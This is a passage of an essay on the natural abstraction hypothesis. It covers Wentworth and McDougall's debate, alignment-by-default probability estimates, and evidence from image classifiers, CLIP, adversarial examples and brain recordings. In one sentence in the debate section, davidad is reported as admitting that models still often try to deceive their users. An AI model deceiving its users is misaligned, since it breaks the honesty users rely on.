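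That is a fair reply for well-separated clumps. Wentworth also concedes that there is continuous variation within each answer, but considers the differences slight. Whether a slight difference matters depends on what the concept is for. Two people with slightly different boundaries for "tree" will understand each other well enough, but an AI that searches hard for the best possible example of a concept may find cases that fall inside one person's boundary and outside the other's.

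Another commenter on the 2021 plan questioned the claim that values play no part in determining the set of natural abstractions. If a summary is still too large for a mind to handle, the mind has to discard some of it. Unlike lossless compression, the best lossy compression of a file depends on what the user cares about. Wentworth replied with the tree DNA example, in which people refer to a summary they have never computed. The example shows that a person can refer to a large abstraction, but not that two minds with different interests will keep the same parts of it.

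### The exchange under the post

Wentworth commented on McDougall's post and called it a "solid piece". His general criticism was that the evidence section mostly lists arguments against the hypothesis and then rebuts them, with little on why anyone should expect it to be true. He then discussed particular passages.

Wentworth first corrected the 70% figure, which McDougall had applied to human values themselves. He said it covered the hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. He was less certain about values themselves.

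Wentworth granted McDougall's condition about similar priors in a technical sense, but thought that data should swamp the prior for an extremely wide range of priors. For two candidate concepts $A$ and $B$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}.$$

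The first term on the right is the prior, which stays fixed while the sum grows with the data. But the sum grows only if $A$ and $B$ predict different observations. If they fit everything the system sees equally well, the prior decides between them however much data there is. McDougall and Wentworth also seem to have meant different things by "prior". McDougall's priors include background knowledge. People lack that knowledge in his quantum mechanics example, so their problem is missing data, which the argument that data outweighs the prior doesn't address.

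Wentworth agreed with the objection that values vary across cultures, calling it the main kind of argument that makes him think values are not a natural abstraction. He did not extend this to concepts in general. His example was snow, which people from snowless places recognise as soon as they see it. He expects the same to be largely true of AI, so that people could use even its unfamiliar concepts until its hardware became so large that some abstractions no longer fit in a human brain.

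McDougall replied to check that he had understood the correction, and suggested liberty as an input to human values. People can agree on what liberty is while disagreeing about why it matters and how much of it to trade for other things. This example stretches Wentworth's category, since Wentworth's own examples were things like trees, cars and other people. Liberty is much closer to "justice", which the 2021 commenter had doubted anyone could recover from the world alone.

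He conceded the point about positive reasons. His thinking had started from the fact that his own abstractions seem natural to him, so he had gone looking for reasons to distrust that impression. He then offered some positive arguments:

- Competition rewarded humans who had good high-level models of their surroundings. Other minds under pressure, for example to save computation, should arrive at the same models, because what makes a model good is a fact about the environment.
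- Neural networks provide some evidence for at least a weak form of the hypothesis. He mentioned CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, and the language model GPT-3.
- Cultures that disagree about values must share enough concepts to disagree at all, so their disagreements might even support some form of the hypothesis.

The argument from competition is reasonable, but Sotala had started from the same premise and reached a different conclusion. Evolution favors concepts that help an organism get what it needs, so minds with different needs may face different pressures. The GPT-3 point comes from Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summary of Wentworth's plan. Shah observed that if you ask GPT-3 a new kind of question, you can be confident it will answer in real words, not random characters. A model trained on human text would almost certainly do this, so it is evidence only for a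 very weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

McDougall added two caveats to the argument from disagreement. European imperialism and other global forces have shaped all cultures, so their concepts are not independent. Human minds are also so alike that we would expect them to share concepts even if those concepts were not natural.

### What the 70% referred to

McDougall's paraphrase was accurate, and Wentworth's correction does not fit his original text very well. *Alignment By Default* gives "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power "end up with a simple embedding of human values" (an embedding is an internal representation). Wentworth applies the 70% to values even after explaining that, unlike trees, they are properties of an object and not objects themselves. The conclusion repeats the figure in almost the same words.

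Wentworth gave reviewers of the 2020 post the same correction. He told one of them that approximately 100% of the people he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction, which suggests that the post's wording was probably at fault. He may have meant inputs all along, or his view may have shifted, but either way he no longer supported the number readers had been using.

It would be tempting to put the new 85% in its place, which would raise the estimate for alignment by default from 7–14% to 8.5–17%. This would be a mistake, because the second stage of that scenario assumes that the system already has a simple representation of values. Let $I$ be the event that the hypothesis holds and the inputs are natural, $V$ that the system has a simple representation of values, and $S$ that the scenario succeeds. Ignoring the chance of $V$ without $I$,

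$$P(S) \approx P(I)\,P(V \mid I)\,P(S \mid V).$$

Wentworth gave at least 0.85 for the first factor and 0.1 to 0.2 for the last, but no number for the middle one. If the middle factor were 0.5, for example, the product would be about 4 to 9%, so a higher figure for inputs is compatible with a lower one for the whole scenario.

McDougall added a note about the correction but maintained that his main argument survived, because natural inputs would still help. If human values take fewer bits to describe using the concepts a system already has than using raw data, the system needs fewer labelled examples to learn them. Wentworth agreed, and said that alignment by default requires only that whatever humans have in place of a utility function adds little complexity to a system that already knows many natural abstractions. $P(V \mid I)$ then depends on how much has to be added, which could be a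 lot. A system may have excellent concepts of people, pain and liberty and still need many examples to learn how a particular society weighs them.

Wentworth's confidence in the general hypothesis has stayed about the same. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to reject it. His doubts about values have, if anything, grown. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he writes that we don't know what human values are, or "even whether they're A Thing at all". He distinguishes them from goodness, which he defines as the messages people spread about what others should value. In his account, a person's values are roughly whatever they yearn for when they imagine it. A commenter objected that he values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of doing their shopping. If people who speak the same language can't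 agree on what "values" refers to, the word does not do very well on Wentworth's quick check.

### Convergence without naturalness

McDougall's caveat about similar minds is a problem for nearly all evidence of shared concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted in May 2026, develops it into a rival position. It proposes that concepts converge as body shapes do in evolution, when learners face similar data and similar pressures, and that a change in either can end the agreement. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. But their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them.

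Some of these pressures are very general. Computation uses energy, so every mind benefits from compressing what it knows. The post therefore predicts that aliens would have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects. It predicts concepts of containers and tools only for aliens that live at a similar scale to ours, and concepts of money and promises only for those that study the Earth or train on human data. It disagrees with Wentworth about what convergence proves, since two similar learners may agree because of how the world is structured or only because they are similar.

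The post applies this to the concept of goodness in AI models. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, has learned a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is natural, training a capable learner on human data might solve part of the alignment problem, and handing decisions over to AI would be safer. If it is merely convergent, human and AI concepts of goodness could agree in almost all ordinary cases but diverge once something optimises hard for them. Wentworth's clustering reply did not resolve this worry about slight differences. The post's author does not know which is true of goodness, natural or merely convergent.

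The researcher davidad is more certain. In *Dialogue*, a written debate from 2026, he says that leading models grasped the natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He admits that models still often try to deceive their users, and that he regained his confidence by talking to language models about the subject. His opponent thinks that neither humans nor AI systems have found such an abstraction, and notes that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Conversations with a model trained on human moral writing can't settle the matter, since both sides would expect it to sound wise on familiar moral questions.

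The first commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questions whether the two hypotheses differ, arguing that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, which nearly every learner faces. On this view, a concept that needed further shared pressures would not be natural in the sense relevant to Wentworth's programme. Another commenter makes a similar point, that wings evolved repeatedly only because physical laws determine what can fly.

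This is a good reply for trees and other everyday objects, and it brings the two positions much closer together. It is less reassuring about values. A third commenter suggested that ideas like "good" converge across human cultures because humans are social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and that intelligent colony insects might not share them. The writer of the first reply also guesses that different kinds of agents would not robustly converge on the human concept of "good".

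## Evidence from neural networks

The rest of McDougall's evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, because researchers can inspect the concepts they have formed. Most are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image for small patterns and combine them layer by layer. Three of his four cases seem to count against the hypothesis, and he attributes all three to the valley of confused abstractions in Olah's graph.

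### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to things that people find obviously distinct, which looks like a failure to separate concepts. McDougall's example is a neuron that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. (*Zoom In*, a 2020 article on image classifiers, describes what appears to be the same neuron, but with cats' legs instead of spiders' legs.)

McDougall suggests that the network has more features to represent than neurons, so some features get "folded over themselves", and a larger network might unfold them. He also suggests that single neurons may be the wrong thing to examine. Either way, he does not consider such neurons a strong objection to any form of the hypothesis.

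Later research has largely supported him. Researchers now call the folding superposition. A network can represent each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity, and it can fit in more directions than neurons if few features are present at once. For example, two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$a=(1,0),\qquad b=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

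When only $a$ is present, the dot product of the activity with each direction is $1$ for $a$ and $-\tfrac12$ for $b$ and $c$. If the network sets negative values to zero, it recovers $a$ exactly. The first neuron helps represent all three features, so its role looks unclear when it is examined alone. The drawback is interference, since the dot products for $a$ and $b$ are each only $\tfrac12$ when the two features occur together.

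To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's activity by adding up a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions match recognisable concepts, even in large language models. But the lists are so far less definitive than the unique abstraction hypothesis would suggest. A longer list often splits one concept into several narrower ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different directions, with only about 30% in common in one large case. These differences may come from the autoencoders rather than the network being studied.

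### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects as people do. They used software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four CNNs then sorted the images into 16 categories. The CNNs had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

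$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%.

McDougall replies that people evolved seeing moving scenes. An ancestor who attended to the fur pattern of a leaping tiger instead of the large orange shape coming at them would have been unlikely to survive. He therefore predicts that models trained on video will favour shape more than models trained on still images do. Wentworth adds in the comments that convolution itself should favour repeating patterns such as texture.

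Convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Geirhos and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture but retrained it on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the conflicting images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed the image to remove texture, and cut it into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. Shuffling nine large pieces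 disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling 36 small ones also disrupts the shapes of its parts.

| Accuracy retained | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

On this measure, the basic ResNet-50 and people both depend mainly on local shape, but people do so much less heavily. Modern training closes much of the gap, and CLIP, a model that links images and text, almost matches people. The type of data also matters, since ResNet-50 relied more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on satellite images and more on colour when they trained it on medical images.

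The test has its own problems, since smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial edges. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, think it does not fully account for fine texture, but they are just as critical of the original test. The original gives the same shape bias to a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. When the researchers asked people to name the textures in the conflicting images, agreement was poor (0.29, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for the shapes. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because the textures were hard to recognise. The networks probably differ from people, but the figures of 96% and 22% exaggerate the difference.

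### McDougall's prediction about video

The most direct test of the video prediction supports it. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, used 194 hours of recordings from a camera on one young child's head. They trained one model on video clips from the recordings and another of the same design on separate frames, then gave both a small number of labelled ImageNet pictures. The video model recognised 69% of new pictures and the image model 57%. The video model's lead was 12 percentage points on pictures redrawn in another style, 9 on sketches and 4 on silhouettes, which suggests it relied less on texture. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because training hid 90% of each clip from the video model but only 80% of each frame from the image model.

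In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on videos chosen to match ImageNet's categories. On images that require attention to shape, its mistakes matched people's more closely than an ordinary ResNet-50's did (0.42 against 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Another video model, R3M, scored only 0.05, so training on video is not enough by itself to make a network's mistakes resemble people's. R3M may have scored low because its training videos covered few of the relevant objects.

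Models can also develop a strong shape bias without video. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used three models that generate still images from text as classifiers, and found shape biases of 92% to 99%. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on still images that were blurred, faint and nearly colourless at first and improved during training, as a child's eyesight does. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, mostly because of the gradual improvement in contrast. A version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and recognised slightly more objects than the ordinary network.

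These scores come from the disputed test, but Lu and colleagues also tested whether models could find abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. Their network, a small image classifier, found 36% of them, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This result doesn't fit the valley explanation well, because GPT-4o and Gemini were far more capable overall than Lu's network but worse at a task people find easy. Here, how a model learned to see mattered more than its general ability, though newer models may have closed the gap.

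### CLIP's neurons for pictures and words

McDougall's example in favour of the hypothesis is the neural network CLIP. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had famously found a similar neuron in humans, which responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. McDougall takes such neurons as support for at least a weak form of the hypothesis.

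Some neurons look more like bundles of associations than concepts. Olah mentions a "yellow" neuron that responds to the colour and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". A "morning" neuron responds to alarm clocks and pancakes. People make the same associations, but they treat pancakes and morning as separate concepts.

CLIP does make mistakes of roughly this kind. When the OpenAI researchers who described these neurons stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Someone with the ordinary concepts of an apple and a label would read the word and still see an apple. CLIP has linked the word to the object, but it has not reliably learned to distinguish an object from something labeled with that object's name.

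The overlap may also come from CLIP's training data, since CLIP learned from captions that people wrote and could copy their categories. CLIP can also lose some of its human-like preference for shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that one version's shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet. If any capable learner settled on shape, a change of task should not have reduced the bias so much.

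### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which McDougall discusses, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors are not blunders that a smarter system would avoid.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which ordinary pictures were each altered slightly until a classifier assigned them to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures still classified 63% of normal test images correctly on a ten-class task, where guessing would get 10%. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that help to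 identify real cats. Networks with other architectures could also learn from the same pictures.

McDougall's reply draws on a geometric model from the paper. Suppose the images of two classes form two clouds, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best linear classifier scores an image $x$ by

$$w \cdot x, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

It gives a large weight to any feature that varies little within each class, even if the two classes differ only slightly on it. For example, let ear shape average $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Let a faint pixel pattern average $+0.1$ for cats and $-0.1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40, and an average cat scores $1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$. To make the classifier label that cat a dog, an attacker has to lower the ear-shape value by 5 or the pixel-pattern value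 by only 0.125.

McDougall concludes that the data led the classifier to draw its boundary in the wrong direction. Training on adversarial examples turns the boundary towards the differences that people care about. He counts this as an example of the valley too, though he acknowledges that the cause here is the data rather than a weak or biased classifier.

"Confused" is a strange word for such a classifier, though, because it is using the better evidence. In the example, the faint pattern alone identifies 98% of animals correctly, while ear shape identifies only 84%. People can't see the pattern, but other architectures can use it too, so this looks like convergence on features that humans lack.

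Wentworth's definition provides a better defence. An abstraction keeps the information that survives noise, so a pattern that disappears after a change of 0.125 is not a natural abstraction, however well it predicts labels in one set of photographs. But this defence concedes that networks readily learn unnatural features when those features help predict the labels. McDougall also agrees with the paper that robust, interpretable models will need human priors built into training, and that more data of the same kind won't be enough. This is a large concession if the world itself is supposed to supply the concepts.

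*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a more hopeful example from Stanislav Fort and a colleague. They trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions and required the answers to agree. Successful attacks on these classifiers made changes that people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

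This result became less impressive in late 2024, when Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr showed that the design had made standard attacks fail without removing the weakness. By adapting their attacks to the design, they reduced its accuracy on a standard set of small images from 62% to 11%. The readable attacks are still interesting, but other attacks also worked.

### What would count against the hypothesis

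McDougall uses the valley to explain three problems that have different causes. Neurons with several meanings come from a lack of capacity, which is what Olah's graph describes. Texture bias comes from architecture and still images, and adversarial examples come from the data. Because any of these causes can put a model in the valley, the valley alone rules out very little. CLIP's human-like neurons count in favour of the hypothesis, although it was no clearer that CLIP had left the valley than that the other models had.

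Each explanation still implies a prediction that could turn out to be false. If capacity is the problem, larger models or better tools should separate the folded features, and to a fair extent the tools have. If still images are the problem, video should help, and it does, though other remedies work at least as well. If narrow data are the problem, richer data should remove adversarial examples without adversarial training. That result would be the strongest evidence of the three, but the work of Fort and his colleague doesn't show it.

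### Similar features in different models

A commenter on McDougall's post pointed out that interpretability researchers discuss closely related ideas under the names "universality" and "convergent learning". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah says that networks with different architectures and training data form the same features, connected by the same circuits. He compares this to the similar anatomy of different animals. Some of the simpler features also appear in animal and human vision.

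This is good evidence for edges and curves, which efficiently describe almost any image. It is weaker for concepts like "dog", which depend more on the choice of photographs and labels. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report a neuron they recognise from another network than one that makes no sense to them.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one model handles images and the other text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. They measured similarity by checking whether items that are close together in one model's internal space are also close together in another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) went further for text, presenting a method that translates one model's internal representations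 into another's without matched examples to learn from.

When a reader asked whether the 2025 paper was evidence for natural abstraction, Wentworth agreed that it technically makes the hypothesis more probable, but said the right way to think about it is that "it's probably irrelevant". By default, he assumes that the researchers behind any empirical machine learning paper are not measuring what they think they are. If the result was nearly as likely without natural abstractions, it barely changes the probability of the hypothesis.

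Wentworth's caution is reasonable for this paper. The models all learned from human writing, so they might agree because of what people write rather than because of how the world is structured. The dispute over texture bias also shows that a famous measurement can be misleading, in that case as evidence against the hypothesis. But his caution goes too far as a rule for all empirical papers. He considers the hypothesis largely empirical, so some experiment has to be able to change his mind. The reader suggested one improvement, which was to compare models trained on English with models trained on another language. A stronger test would use models trained on data that people neither wrote nor selected.

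### Comparing networks with brains

McDougall finally proposes to compare AI and human concepts directly, by recording a person's brain activity while they think about something and looking for a matching pattern in a network. He expects this to be difficult because brains are much harder to study than artificial networks. He overstates the difficulty when he says that nobody can isolate activity in humans down to the individual neuron, since the Halle Berry neuron, which he mentions himself, was found with electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. But such recordings are rare and cover only a tiny part of the brain.

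A commenter replied that many researchers had already found that deep networks predict brain scans quite well. Such comparisons began years before McDougall's post. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) compared networks with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a region that supports object recognition, and suggested using macaque recordings as a stand-in for human ones. It also noted that the result could depend on how long the animal sees an image, whether it is performing a task, and how researchers convert the recordings into numbers.

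*Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026) shows how a good match between a network and the brain can mislead. The researchers recorded from 131 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques as they watched 300-millisecond videos. Networks trained on still images predicted the early responses fairly well and the later ones much less well. Video networks did modestly better on the later responses.

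Dunnhofer and colleagues then trained decoders to read an object's direction of motion from activity in the macaques' brains and in the networks. They tested the decoders on videos in which random pixels moved as the object had, with none of its shape or texture. The decoders still worked on the macaques' brain activity but did no better than chance on the video networks' activity. The networks had apparently tracked changes in how objects look, which accompany motion in ordinary videos.

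*SemanticMoments* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that recognise actions. The objects and scenery in a video often reveal the action, so a model can score well without learning much about movement. This complicates McDougall's hopes for video, since a model can train on it and still learn mostly from how things look. It also limits what a comparison with human brains could show using only ordinary scenes, because a network can match the brain's activity on those scenes without sharing its concept of motion.
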